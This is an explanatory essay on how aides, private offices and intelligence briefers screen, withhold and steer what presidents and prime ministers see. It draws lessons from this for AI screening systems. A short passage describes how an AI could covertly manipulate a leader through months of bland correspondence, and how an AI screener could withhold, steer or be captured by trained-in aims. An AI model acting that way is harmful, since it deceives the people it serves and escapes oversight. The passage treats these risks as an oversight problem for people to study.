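# How Staff Control What Heads of Government See, and What It Teaches About AI Screening

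## How information reaches a head of government

A head of government, such as the president of the United States or the prime minister of the United Kingdom, sees only a small part of what other people send. Aides open the letters, read the papers, answer the telephone and keep the diary, so they decide much of what the leader knows. A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides which people, papers or messages reach a leader. Gatekeepers don't have to be senior or mean any harm, and even a volunteer who sorts letters does some gatekeeping.

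Britain has had such people for longer than America has. A private office is a small team of officials that manages a minister's or prime minister's papers, diary and calls. Downing Street has had one in some form since at least the nineteenth century, according to the Institute for Government's *What is No.10 Downing Street?*. American presidents relied instead on their cabinet secretaries, the heads of the big departments. Brookings' *Cabinet secretaries versus the White House staff* recounts that the official White House staff began with six advisers around 1939 and had grown to more than 500 people by the mid-1970s. Many of them did work that the departments used to do, and cabinet secretaries resented the younger staffers who now stood between them and the president.

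### Why some filter is unavoidable

The most obvious reason for staff to screen a leader's mail is its volume. Mike Kelleher, who ran Barack Obama's correspondence office, put the daily total at 10,000 paper letters, 1,000 faxes, 3,000 telephone calls and 100,000 emails, according to *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024), a guide for incoming White House staff. Obama asked in his first week to see ten letters a day, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports in *How many letters does the president receive daily?* On those figures, about one written message in 11,000 reached him. Washingtonian's *Anatomy* (2012) follows the paper letters through security tests to a reading room, where staff, interns and volunteers read the roughly 5,000 a day that remained after a first round. Fiona Reeves, another director of the office under Obama, told 99% Invisible that she had 45 staff,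 35 interns and about 300 volunteers, so the first person to judge whether a letter mattered was quite possibly unpaid.

Most letters from the public don't need a president's attention, so they are easier to handle than material from inside government. Haddon (2019) notes in *Becoming Prime Minister*, citing Margaret Thatcher's memoirs, that Thatcher took home up to three boxes of official papers every evening and four at weekends. Fox News obtained twelve days of Donald Trump's internal schedule and counted around 21 meetings, calls or events a day over roughly ten hours, or about one every half hour. Walcott and Cohen (2021) write in *The Office of the Chief of Staff* that if everything intended for the president arrived, the president "would be swamped", and they say the same of visitors, up to and including the vice president.

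Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton both started without a strong gatekeeper, in what Walcott and Cohen call a "spokes-of-the-wheel" arrangement with the president at the centre, and both later turned to a strong chief of staff. Trump went the other way in November 2026, when his new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, told associates that he would neither limit access to the president nor filter the ideas people pitched to him, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *Inside Stephen Miller's frenetic first week as White House chief of staff*. Even if Miller does this, a president with 21 appointments a day cannot read or hear everything, so the choice passes to someone else, such as the official who stacks the papers, the aide standing nearest, or whichever adviser saw him last.

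### The routes in, and who works on them

Visitors are the most visible route. In Washington, most people need the chief of staff's agreement to see the president, but presidents often give a few advisers "walk-in" privileges. Access in London can be even more limited. Nick Hurd, a minister of state between 2017 and 2019, told the Institute for Government that he had dealt directly with prime ministers on the issues he handled only a handful of times. His other dealings with them went through proxies.

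Most decisions reach a head of government on paper. An American president gets decision memos, bills awaiting signature, draft speeches and a nightly briefing book. A British prime minister gets the red box every evening and every weekend, with papers for decision and for information. Haddon describes ministers, departments and other parts of No.10 lobbying to get their business into the box.

Intelligence comes through its own channel. US intelligence agencies prepare a daily summary for the president, called the President's Daily Brief (PDB), and adapt its format to each president. Obama had twelve to fourteen pages on a tablet with links to supporting material, while Trump preferred one to three pages of bullet points and pictures. Telephone calls are also important, especially those from other leaders. Obama called David Cameron within half an hour of Cameron's arrival in Downing Street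 as prime minister.

Leaders also pick up information for themselves from television, newspapers, social media and their own phones. Staff have the least control over this route, but it can still have a gatekeeper. Raw Story's *Trump's 'human binkie' gatekeeps what reaches him with one-word tipoff* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, says that Trump's aide Natalie Harp, nicknamed "the human printer", has become one of the most direct pipelines to him. A route by which information reaches the leader without passing the usual gatekeeper is called a bypass. Harp's case suggests that information that bypasses one gatekeeper may still pass through another.

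Five offices recur in the history of these routes:

- The chief of staff manages the leader's staff and has the main say over who and what gets in. Gavin Barwell, who did the job for Theresa May, told the Institute for Government that it included sitting outside the prime minister's office and controlling who entered.
- The staff secretary is the White House official through whom papers for the president pass, and who makes sure the right people have commented on them first. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions* specify someone without a policy agenda of their own.
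- The national security adviser brings together advice on foreign affairs and defence, and in Washington is roughly the chief of staff's equal in that field. Some of this adviser's most secret papers have gone to presidents without passing the staff secretary.
- The intelligence briefer is an officer who presents the PDB in person, answers questions on it and takes further questions back to the agencies.
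- The private office, under a civil servant with the title of principal private secretary, does for a British prime minister much of what the staff secretary and the schedulers do for a president. It also summarises papers, as an account of ministers' offices by the Institute for Government (2023) makes clear.

The people, titles and structures change quickly, but the functions have lasted longer. Ben Moss became White House staff secretary on 2 September 2026 (RedState, *Trump Reveals Who Will Be Replacing His Staff Secretary at White House*, 2026), and No.10 is reorganising around a planned Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency*, 2026).

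### Screening, withholding, steering, isolation and capture

A hypothetical prime minister must decide by Friday whether to sign a contract for a dam. An engineer in the water ministry writes that the rock under the site leaks. The letter goes to a private secretary.

*Screening* means examining incoming material and deciding whether, when and in what form the leader gets it. The secretary checks that the engineer exists, asks the ministry's chief geologist whether the claim is serious, and puts the letter in Wednesday's box with a half-page summary on top. Even when screening works properly, as it has here, the prime minister may read the summary and skip the letter.

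*Withholding* means that a gatekeeper has something relevant and keeps it from the leader. The secretary withholds the letter if he leaves it in a drawer, even for a decent reason, such as the prime minister being ill or the geologist not having replied. Throwing out a hundred letters about what to name the dam would not be withholding, because they have no bearing on Friday's decision.

*Steering* means influencing the leader's decision through the choice, order, wording or timing of what the leader sees. This time staff put the letter in the box, but they place it behind three glowing reports from the contractor, and their summary mentions "some technical queries". Or they put the full letter on top, but on Friday night, after the signing. Steering is hard to catch because everything the prime minister reads may be true. It is also hard to avoid altogether, since any summary has to put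 something first.

*Isolation* means that a leader lacks important facts or views and has no working way to get them. With the letter in the drawer, the prime minister can still learn of the leak if the water minister can raise it in cabinet or a newspaper can print it. But if the water minister must also go through the secretary, and the secretary picks the press cuttings, the prime minister is isolated. A few sensible time-saving rules, added one at a time, could produce this without anyone planning it.

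*Capture* is control of the gatekeeper by an outside party or by the gatekeeper's own aims. For example, a contractor may have promised the secretary a job, or the secretary may have staked his reputation on the dam. A captured secretary may still handle papers on all other subjects impeccably.

### An AI screener in the same office

The secretary's job could also be given to an AI screener, an AI system that reads incoming material first and blocks, ranks, summarises or labels it for a human. It could read all 100,000 of a day's emails, but it could make two kinds of error. A false alarm stops or flags sound material, as when the screener marks the engineer's letter as the work of a crank. If it lets through a forged geological report that clears the site, the error is a miss, meaning that harmful material reaches the leader. The screener could also withhold and steer, as the secretary could.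 Capture might come from an aim left by its training or from anyone able to change its instructions.

Besides saving labour, AI safety researchers have another reason to want such a system. They worry that AI systems will become very good at persuasion and that somebody will use one to influence a chosen person. It could write under a plausible human name, keep up a correspondence for months, and pick each message for its effect on the target while keeping it bland enough to escape notice. A head of government is one of the few people worth that much trouble, because one signature can commit a country. A busy private secretary who sees one message at a time would be unlikely to spot the pattern. The proposed system would therefore have an AI of comparable skill read each message first and tell the recipient what effect the sender seems to intend. Researchers disagree about whether any AI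 could reliably distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

Presidents and prime ministers have lived with human screeners for generations, which makes them the nearest thing to a precedent.

### Four questions for judging a filter

An aide who holds back a letter may be serving the leader or betraying them. Four questions help distinguish the two cases.

1. *Was the material false or manipulative?* A forged report is false. A true report is manipulative if it works on the leader in a way the leader would reject on noticing it, for instance through an invented deadline. Material that is merely unwelcome or one-sided is neither.
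2. *Had the leader authorised the filter?* Authority can be explicit, or it can grow out of habit. Richard Nixon hated to get more than a page on a decision memo, one of his staff secretaries recalled. That is permission to cut, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to cut the strongest objection. Some leaders authorise by silence: the Institute for Government warns new ministers that a private office without clear direction can easily fill their diaries with whatever meetings it judges necessary.
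3. *Could the leader get the material another way?* The other way has to work in practice. A minister who may in theory telephone, and never does, is no use here, and neither is a file that the leader has no reason to ask for.
4. *Whose aims did the filter serve?* They might be the leader's, the country's, the gatekeeper's own or an outsider's, and often they are several of these at once.

Obama's ten letters show how the answers combine. The office kept back nearly everything, and most of what it kept back was presumably sincere. The first question therefore doesn't justify the filter, but the others do. Obama had asked for it and set the number himself, and he could learn what the public thought from polls, Congress and the press. The filter also seems to have served his aims. Kelleher said that he picked messages that gave a reader a chill. NBC Washington's *Ten Letters Reach Obama Each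 Day* quotes him, from the New York Times, as adding, "I send him letters that are uncomfortable." A gatekeeper looking after his own comfort would be unlikely to choose such letters. The harder cases are those in which an aide keeps back something true, without permission, and sincerely believes it is for the leader's good.

### A skewed record

The evidence for that favourable verdict on the ten letters comes largely from the man who chose them. Much of the history of gatekeeping also relies on gatekeepers' accounts of their own work. Tenpas and Hult base their account of the staff secretary's office on interviews with people who worked in and around it, including Jon Huntsman, who remembered his system of coloured folders for Nixon as "almost fool-proof and fail-safe". Walcott and Cohen praise Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, for holding back Nixon's vindictive orders until the president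 admitted that this had been for the best, but their source is Haldeman's autobiography. The story may be accurate, but Haldeman was less likely to include an occasion when Nixon had been right and he had been wrong.

British evidence is no better. Haddon takes many of her details from prime ministers' memoirs and unnamed civil servants. Alun Evans, himself a former principal private secretary, calls private offices "unseen junction boxes". His history of them draws on archives and dozens of interviews with officials and the politicians they served, according to Civil Service World.

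Official inquiries correct for some of this, since they can demand documents and question witnesses. But governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong, so they overrepresent failure, just as memoirs overrepresent success. Leaks tend to come from people with a side in a quarrel. The documents may also be incomplete. Morgan McSweeney, formerly chief of staff to the British prime minister Keir Starmer, complained in September 2026 that anything written inside government can become the subject of a freedom of information request, and that this discourages difficult thinking. *A vrut un „guvern în afara guvernului". Planul omului lui Starmer* (Moise, 2026) relays his remarks from POLITICO. If he is right, people in government are especially unlikely to write frankly about what to keep from the prime minister.

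The worst gap in the evidence is that the surviving cases can show how filters work and how they fail, but not how often. No archive can fill this gap, because a forged letter that a clerk throws away leaves no trace, and neither does a sound warning that a secretary sends back and nobody misses. Even the staff may not know. An aide in Clinton's White House told interviewers that his office had considered a serious system for tracking whether staff answered the questions the president wrote on his papers, but had decided it was not worth the time. He said that some things were undoubtedly missed, but not important ones. It is hard to see how he could have been sure of that without the tracking system.

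## Controlling the leader's visitors and papers

Before Clinton read a paper and wrote his questions on it, officials had checked it, circulated it for comment, shortened it and chosen when to deliver it. Each official had some discretion, which is easiest to see by following one document.

### A memo's route through the White House

Suppose the leaking dam were in the United States, and the president's domestic policy staff wrote a memo urging him to pay for it. Tenpas and Hult quote enough former staff secretaries to show what would happen to the memo, though the details vary by administration.

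The memo goes first to the staff secretary's office, where assistants working in two shifts log it. The staff secretary checks whether lawyers have read it, whether it sets out real options and whether it contradicts something the president said last week. If it falls short, he sends it back. Even this check gives him a chance to influence decisions, because a memo sent back three times may arrive too late for the decision it was meant to inform. A memo can also wait because the president is busy. Phillip Brady, a staff secretary to George H.W. Bush, said he would not forward a think piece on a distant subject while something like the Gulf War was taking up the president's time.

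Next the memo goes round for comment. Jerry Jones, who did the job for Nixon and Gerald Ford, started with a checklist of the offices that usually saw papers on a subject, added anyone else whose opinion seemed useful, and gave them all until close of business two days later. He described his job as killing ideas. He sent each idea to its "natural enemy", and if it survived, it was worth pursuing. The dam proposal would go to the budget office, which would attack the cost, and to the aides who deal with Congress. But Jones also said that the staff secretary had "almost total authority" over who received a paper, so he chose which critics saw each idea. If he left out the one agency with a geologist, the memo would come back with four sincere endorsements and no mention of the rock.

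When a document arrived with limits on who could see it, Brady would phone the sender and ask whether one more adviser should know about it. He made these judgments quickly and, by his own account, often with inadequate information.

The comments then have to get into the memo, whose author may not want them there. James Cicconi, Brady's predecessor, had commenters write to his office and copy the author. He could then see which objections the author had ignored, ask why, and overrule the author if he wasn't satisfied. Without this check, the person proposing the dam would decide how much opposition to it the president saw.

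The staff secretary puts a summary note on top of the papers sent to the president. One former staff secretary condensed six or seven pages to a sheet of about six inches by nine, giving the issue, the decision required and each adviser's position. Writing this note gives the staff secretary more power over a busy reader than anyone else who handles the papers. Time's *How Nixon's White House Works* reports that an aide to Dwight Eisenhower told Clark Clifford, an adviser to several Democratic presidents, that the staff spared Eisenhower night work by cutting 150-page memoranda to two pages. Clifford replied that if he could write the two pages, he would be president instead of Eisenhower.

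Staff also decide when the leader receives a paper. Andrew Card, a deputy chief of staff under George H. W. Bush, asked whether the president had to have each paper that day. Cicconi found that Bush would read and understand a long memo on Middle East strategy on a working day, but would get far more from it over coffee on the porch at Camp David. Bush returned memos he read there with extensive notes in the margins. Cicconi used this knowledge to get good work a careful reading, but an aide who disliked a memo could have used it to send the memo on a working day, when Bush would get less from it.

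Finally the president marks his choice, and the staff secretary returns the memo to the office that sent it, which must make sure someone carries out the decision. Jones called this part of the job a "conveyor belt". Jon Huntsman had at most 48 hours to act on each note from Nixon's yellow pads, and he chased anyone who hadn't answered within hours. Some decisions never reach the president because an official has judged them routine. Lisa Brown, a staff secretary under Obama, often authorised the autopen, a machine that reproduces the president's signature, once Obama had dealt with a similar matter. Walcott and Cohen report that Leon Panetta, as Clinton's chief of staff, settled many questions himself and briefed the president on the important ones.

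### The prime minister's box

In Downing Street the private office does several of these jobs. The water minister's private office would normally send a proposal for the dam as a letter to the No. 10 private secretary who handles that subject. (White House staff once tried to divide papers in a similar way, with one deputy for foreign affairs and one for domestic, but the subjects overlapped so much that the plan collapsed almost immediately.) The private secretary can ask the ministry for more evidence, consult the Treasury, or suggest that ministers settle the matter among themselves. The last option is often sensible, but the prime minister may then never learn there was a dispute.

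If the letter goes forward, the private secretary writes a short covering note and decides whether it belongs with the papers for decision or those for information. A prime minister with three boxes to get through, as Thatcher sometimes had, is likely to skip something, and may well skip a paper marked for information. The order also matters, because the prime minister will be more tired when reading the last papers. Haddon's account of ministers and departments lobbying to get their business into the box suggests that they think the selection involves judgment.

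The prime minister reads the paper at night and leaves a tick or a comment. A tick is more likely if the note ends "Content to proceed?" than if it ends "The geologist disagrees. Would you like to see her?", which is more likely to lead to a meeting. In the morning the private secretary writes to the ministry with the decision, and the ministry acts on that letter. A tick comes without reasons, so the private secretary has to supply some of the words. The same tick might fairly be reported as "The prime minister is content" or as "The prime minister is content, provided the rock is sound", but only the second wording would stop the contract.

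### The honest broker rule

An honest broker is an aide who presents all serious views fairly, regardless of their own. Practically every former official whose interviews Walcott and Cohen used thought the role essential for a chief of staff. A predecessor told James Baker, chief of staff to Ronald Reagan and later to the elder Bush, not to use the process to impose his own policy views. A broker may give opinions when the president asks, but may not let them influence the routing list or the cover note. Other people also have to believe that the broker is fair. Todd Stern, one of Clinton's staff secretaries, said that if his office had slanted things, it would have lost the confidence of the people who wrote the papers.

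An aide can break this rule without writing anything false, and sometimes without writing anything at all. Cicconi would sit through a fierce argument in a cabinet council and later receive a decision memo in which everyone seemed to agree. When he called the dissenters, they said they hadn't wanted to sound argumentative, and he made them add their objections to the memo. An aide who preferred the other side could have passed it on unchanged.

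Staff can also limit the options presented. In February 2017 Reince Priebus, Trump's first chief of staff, called a meeting at Mar-a-Lago on replacing Obama's health care law. The senior advisers were given only the House Republicans' plan, according to TVNewsCheck's *Kelly moves to control the information Trump sees*, which carries a report by Politico. Domestic policy aides had earlier developed other proposals, which were left out of the meeting, though everything said there about the House plan may have been accurate.

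Staff can also influence a president when they are alone with him. Joel Kaplan, a deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, sometimes had two or three minutes with Bush like this, and he thought it would demoralise his colleagues if he used that time to undermine what they had said. They couldn't have answered him, because they wouldn't have known he had done it.

Checking the cover note for false statements would catch none of this. A better test is whether the losing side would recognise its own argument if shown the whole packet. The same test would suit an AI screener that writes summaries.

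The remedies also depend on an honest person. Cicconi sometimes wrote to Bush that Jack Kemp, the housing secretary, held stronger views than the memo showed, and that the president might want to call him. These notes were good brokerage, but Cicconi still decided which disagreements to flag.

### Haldeman's ban on end-running

Much of the modern American system goes back to a meeting on 19 December 1968, a month before Nixon took office. According to HistoryNet, Haldeman set out his rules for the new staff while the speechwriter William Safire took notes. Nothing would go to Nixon until staff had checked its accuracy, consulted the other offices concerned and had competent people review it. Haldeman also banned "end-running", in which someone with an agenda meets the president privately and leaves with an order that nobody else has examined. He said it was the principal occupation of 98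 percent of the people in the bureaucracy, and warned staff that they would lose their White House jobs if they did it.

Papers moved quickly under these rules. One aide told *Time* he knew Nixon would see anything he had ready by two in the afternoon that same night. Haldeman insisted that people with an overwhelming reason to see the president still got in, such as the Postmaster General during a postal strike. His diary suggests that he saw the risk of closing off too much. In April 1969, he wrote that the domestic adviser John Ehrlichman had to get the White House speaking with one voice "while still keeping open all channels of input" (Haldeman, 1969, *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*).

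Reporters called Haldeman and Ehrlichman the Berlin Wall and blamed them for isolating Nixon. Haldeman's assistant Larry Higby said that Haldeman tried to get more people in, but Nixon wanted to be left alone with his memos. Higby was hardly neutral, but a White House tape supports him. In a transcript printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Nixon explains that he avoids staff meetings because someone would leak, and that he tells nobody anything important, including his secretaries of state and defence. Haldeman replies that it is a horrible way to have to work, but essential. Nixon had therefore authorised the filter and chosen much of his own isolation, but he was no better informed for having chosen it.

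Nixon himself also arranged for some people to bypass Haldeman's system. Charles Colson, a favourite of his, came and went from the Oval Office and accepted the dubious orders that Haldeman had learned to ignore. When asked in 1986 how the Watergate scandal had come about, Haldeman answered that "the system was not followed". That explanation suited Haldeman, who had designed the system, and it is at best half right. He joined the cover-up himself, so following his procedures could not have saved Nixon from it. Within days of the Watergate arrests, he was discussing with Nixon how to pay the burglars for their silence and how to have the CIA stop the FBI's investigation.

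### Carter's wheel

Jimmy Carter campaigned soon after Watergate and didn't want a chief of staff like Haldeman. His top assistants were supposed to be equal spokes of the wheel. Time's *How Jimmy's Staff Operates*, written early in his term, found that Hamilton Jordan, then 32, already had more influence than the others. Jordan refused to be considered chief of staff and said he didn't want to get between Carter and the cabinet. A friend told Time that Jordan disliked the internal disputes and paper flow that came with such a job.

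Jordan had nevertheless made his ally Rick Hutcheson staff secretary. Mark Siegel, who also worked for Carter, thought Jordan knew that whoever controlled the paper would control the presidency. If Siegel was right, Carter's White House had a gatekeeper, though nobody held that title or took responsibility for the role.

Carter spent more than two years managing the White House largely by himself. His aide Landon Butler remembered him as "very hands-on" in virtually every aspect of setting it up. Ford had tried something similar and concluded that it placed too big a burden on the president. By July 1979 Carter was fighting a reputation as an indecisive amateur, and he reshuffled his cabinet and named Jordan chief of staff, with vast authority over policy and personnel, as NZPA-Reuter's *President names Chief of Staff* reported. Jordan's successor, Jack Watson, discussed the problems of those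 early years without a chief of staff in an interview for the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*.

Carter gave up the spokes-of-the-wheel system because the work was too much for one man and because he needed to look in command. Since he made the change partly for appearances, it is hard to tell how much it improved his decisions. Walcott and Cohen don't count Jordan as a strong chief of staff, even after he had the title.

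### Kelly's rules for Trump

In the summer of 2017, Hemme, an intern in the staff secretary's office, wrote on the White House website that the office was responsible for all information flowing into the Oval Office (*The Information Gatekeepers to the Oval Office*, 2017). But *Kelly's new mission*, in The New York Times, described people wandering in all day, aides slipping Trump news articles from dubious sources, and policy that often depended on who had spoken to him last. In his first week in office, his advisers Steve Bannon and Stephen Miller had pushed two orders across his desk, one of them the ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries.

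John Kelly, a retired Marine general, became chief of staff on 31 July. That day he told senior aides that they would need an appointment to enter the Oval Office. He exempted Trump's wife and younger son, and Ivanka Trump when she came as a daughter rather than as a member of staff. Bender and Ballhaus (2017) report in *Kelly's Rules for Trump's West Wing* that when two officials began arguing in front of the president during a meeting on China that week, Kelly sent both out until they had resolved their differences.

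Kelly set out his rules in two memos on 21 August. Everything for the president, including news articles, had to go first to Rob Porter, the staff secretary, and then to Kelly for approval. The Axios headline *John Kelly cuts down on Infowars, Charles Johnson stories* suggests what he was trying to keep out. For each policy, a "decision memo" would combine the views of cabinet departments and White House councils and give the president several options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Aides had been dashing off executive orders in days and now expected them to take weeks.

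The new rules were neutral on paper but favoured some policies in practice. According to a September report quoted by Political Wire (2017), staff who opposed Trump's moderate turn on immigration had lost their unfettered access to him. So had outside allies who used to text his bodyguard, Keith Schiller, and often got a quick call back from the president. Restricting access hurts people who rely on walking in more than people who write memos. Kelly therefore influenced which views reached Trump, though he may not have intended to.

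Trump soon found ways round Kelly. He rang friends on his personal mobile phone, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Reportedly Circumvents Kelly By Calling Friends On Personal Cell Phone*, which cites the Washington Post. The Hill's *Trump has given staffers assignments and told them not to tell Kelly*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he called aides to the residence in the evening and gave them secret tasks, and that friends sent him messages through his wife. Some of the aides didn't do what he asked because they feared crossing Kelly.

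Kelly's control didn't last. By the spring of 2018 Trump was leaving him out of important decisions and had spoken to Vladimir Putin without him on the line, according to MPR News' *'Tired of being told no,' Trump freezes out chief of staff* (2018). Kelly's rules seem to have kept some bad material off Trump's desk, but they can't have isolated him, because he had a telephone and a television, and his wife was willing to carry messages.

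### One gate or open access

Former chiefs of staff mostly favour a single route to the president, and their best argument is about fairness. Baker worried about what he called "oh-by-the-way decisions", which a president makes when a cabinet member catches him on his way out of a meeting and puts his case without his opponents knowing that the question has come up. With a single route, the likely opponents of a proposal also get to make their case. Walcott and Cohen agree, arguing that only someone who monitors the full flow of paper can make sure that it includes every relevant view. Dick Cheney, Ford's second chief of staff, told HistoryNet that nearly every president ends up with Haldeman's system, whatever he thinks when he arrives.

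The person best placed to notice a missing view may be the one who removed it. Donald Regan, Baker's successor under Reagan, guarded the president so closely that Reagan's friends had to speak publicly to reach the president. Yet Regan's control didn't produce careful decisions. The Tower Commission, which investigated the administration's secret arms sales to Iran, found that he had asserted more personal control over the staff than almost any recent chief of staff, and that he, as much as anyone, should have insisted on an orderly process.

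Mack McLarty, Clinton's first chief of staff, defended a looser system, saying that Clinton wanted a wide range of opinions and that staff have to work in a way that suits the president. Howard Baker, who replaced Regan, said that every day somebody at the senior staff meeting told him something he hadn't known. The scholar Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which rival advisers argue before the leader under fair rules.

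Comparing how successful presidents were can't settle whether a leader should have a single gatekeeper. Nixon's staff tightly controlled access to him and he resigned, while Carter appointed a chief of staff and lost the next election. Presidents also tend to change the system when they are already in trouble, and most of the people who favour a single gatekeeper once held that job.

But the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Circulating a paper among staff gives the leader more views, whereas restricting visitors gives him fewer, so a leader can have a strict rule for papers and a looser one for visitors. Reagan came close to this while James Baker worked for him. William Casey, the director of the CIA, always wanted to see the president alone. Baker said that as long as Reagan told his staff about these meetings, they could ask whether he really wanted to do what he had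 agreed to. The leader can then hear anyone, but critics see what he says in private before it becomes an order. This arrangement seems better, but it requires a leader who reports his own conversations, and Trump was telling people to hide them.

### When the chief of staff is away

Written procedures are supposed to work no matter who is on duty. In September 2026, Trump banned reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House while Susie Wiles, then his chief of staff, was out of town. The Daily Beast's *White House Staff Blame Media Ban on President Being Left Unsupervised*, relaying Politico, says many people in the West Wing learned of the ban from his Friday afternoon post on Truth Social. By Saturday, security staff were taking the reporters' badges. The sources said Trump had raised the idea before and decided to act on it while Wiles was away.

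This story may be unreliable because the sources are unnamed, Politico was one of the banned outlets, and embarrassed staff might prefer to blame an absence. Even if Wiles had been there, she might only have delayed the ban. But if the account is right, the safeguard was Wiles herself, and no deputy or required signature took her place while she was away. Anyone who knew her travel plans could have avoided her scrutiny by waiting until she was gone to propose an idea.

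## Selecting and condensing intelligence

Secret intelligence reaches an American president mostly through a chain of analysts, editors and briefers, rather than through the staff secretary and the chief of staff. Agents, satellites and intercepts produce far more than one person could read, and the chain reduces it to the few items in the President's Daily Brief.

In the summer of 1961, John F. Kennedy's White House was getting more intelligence publications than it could handle, and his brother Robert complained that he had missed something he should have seen. The PDB began when Kennedy's military aide, Chester Clifton, asked the CIA for one publication containing everything worth the president's attention, ideally small enough for a breast pocket, according to *First Callers*, Treverton's (2013) study for the agency. Clifton said he wanted it so that he didn't have to fuss with all the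 others. The CIA would now select the material, which Clifton had partly done himself.

### How an item gets in

Treverton describes a typical production day in about 1995, when the CIA still ran the whole process. Early on the morning before delivery, briefers who had just seen their readers told the PDB staff what the readers had asked about and what they wanted more of. The staff compared this with new material from secret sources and with that day's *Washington Post*, *New York Times*, *Washington Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, which suggested what would be on everyone's mind. They then looked for offices that could write each item, and kept looking until late afternoon while analysts were already drafting. By eight in the evening, a draft was ready for the CIA's head of analysis to review.

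A slow drought would probably have been left out if no reader had asked about the country, no agent had sent anything new and no newspaper had covered it. Andrew Marshall reviewed the process in 1970 for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He believed that the choice of items depended largely on what seemed timely in the *New York Times* and the wire services, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)*. There is a case for following the news, since reporters will ask the president about the front page and the agencies may know that it is wrong. But a president who already reads newspapers needs less help with the subjects they cover.

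Editors also check items against each other and against earlier conclusions. Beth Sanner, who ran the PDB and then briefed Trump in his first term, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that she wanted her staff to ask the government's senior regional analysts whether a dissent was valid and whether a new item was consistent with the previous conclusion. Checking for consistency catches careless contradictions, but it could also make an old mistake harder to drop, because only analysts who have changed their minds have to explain themselves.

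The number of readers affects what writers are willing to put in a briefing. George H.W. Bush, who had once run the CIA, limited the PDB to about six senior officials besides himself. He thought that if people faxed and photocopied it, its writers would hold back to protect their sources and he would get a less frank assessment. Under Clinton the number of readers rose to nearly two dozen, so more people could spot an error, but the writers had more reason to be cautious. Trump's second administration cut the list because it feared leaks. Lillis, Atwood and Cohen reported for CNN in 2025 that Susie Wiles had at first approved each reader personally, though only one of their five sources said so.

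### What the briefer adds

The finished document still contains more than most readers will take in, so the briefer selects again. CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer* follows an officer who briefed a cabinet secretary. He got to work at 2:30 in the morning and spent up to about two hours reading reports that analysts had flagged for him and the past day's finished analysis. By four he had chosen what to show. From five, the people who had written the articles came in to coach him, because briefers are usually experts on only one or two regions. At eight he had about 15 minutes with the secretary, for which he had prepared the equivalent of some 20 graduate essays. By 9:30 he was back for a meeting where all the briefers compared their readers' reactions, and he spent the rest of his working day getting answers to the secretary's questions.

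Senior officials in three administrations told Treverton's researchers or earlier interviewers that they valued the briefers at least as much as the document. A reader can ask a briefer how the agency knows something, and a good briefer comes back the next day with the answer. Several officials preferred to read the State Department's *Morning Summary*, which had more of a point of view and was produced much more cheaply by a small office.

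The briefer matters most when the president doesn't read. Sanner said that Trump didn't, and that she or her predecessor briefed him aloud two or three times a week for half an hour to an hour. She thought this worked well, because she could combine items from several agencies into a connected story instead of going through six unrelated ones. But if she left something out, Trump wouldn't find it in the document that evening. Her safeguard was that other senior officials had the same document and could walk in or telephone if anything was urgent.

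Sanner saw her job as bringing Trump the news that everyone else had an incentive to soften. His advisers would ask whether she was going to brief him on some awkward item, and were pleased when she said yes. She said he was never upset with her for disagreeing with him. Like many gatekeepers, she gave a favourable account of her own work, but she was frank about how someone could corrupt it. An official could tell the briefer to leave an item out. The director of national intelligence or the CIA director could also wait until the briefer finished and then tell the president that the analysis was poor. In either case, an investigator who later read the written PDB would see nothing wrong with it.

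An intelligence briefing can also turn into a discussion of policy. In his second term George W. Bush held "deep dives", in which the analyst who knew most about a subject briefed him in person, sometimes for more than half an hour. Even before these began, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had complained that Bush was discussing policy with intelligence officers without the people responsible for it. The analysts were alone with the president and he was asking them what to do, though they hadn't necessarily done anything wrong. The White House put the deep dives on a schedule and invited the relevant cabinet members. The remedy for what James Baker called "oh-by-the-way decisions" was much the same.

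The number of briefings a president attends is a poor measure of how much he knows. NBC News counted 14 PDB sessions in the first months of Trump's second term, compared with 55 in a similar period of his first, 90 for Joe Biden and 63 for Obama, according to International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama*. Townhall (2025), a conservative site, reported that the White House and the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, attacked the NBC story. When Politico published a similar count, a White House spokesman said that Trump was in regular touch with his national security team. Sanner pointed out that Clinton had also taken almost no briefings, but he had read the PDB. A president who neither reads nor listens has to rely on what his advisers remember to mention.

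### How the leader's reactions shape the next brief

A president can correct the selection at the 9:30 meeting. If he asks why a foreign minister resigned, the staff can commission an item on it for the next day. After a year of this, they should know his needs fairly well.

Briefers also learn what a president likes. Suppose he perks up at every item on terrorism and sighs at every item on crop failures. The briefers report both reactions accurately, the staff respond sensibly, and within a few months he hears a lot about terrorism and almost nothing about crops, even though nobody decided to hide a famine from him. An AI screener that learned to rank items from a leader's clicks and reading times would develop the same fault faster.

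A leader's anger is worse than boredom because it can stop people from writing. In November 2026 two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts had become careful not to write assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. They didn't name the topics, according to *'Little lily pads'*, the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, said on the record that analysts still did the work but that Trump treated unwelcome information as disloyalty. Curlee has reason to be bitter, since she says Trump's National Security Council fired her for being transgender. But analysts did have a precedent to worry about. The head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, lost his job in May 2025, apparently because an assessment touching on Venezuela didn't fit the administration's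 policy.

An honest briefer can't make up for this. Sanner could insist on including an awkward item only if somebody had written it, and an inspector who searched thoroughly for withheld papers would find none.

### Nixon's envelopes

John Helgerson, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote *Getting to Know the President*, the agency's history of briefings for candidates and presidents-elect. He had briefed Clinton after the 1992 election. He interviewed other briefers and several presidents, including Ford and the elder Bush, and used the agency's files, according to Al Jazeera's *يطالعها ترمب يوميا.. ماذا تحوي الصحيفة الأكثر سرية في العالم؟*.

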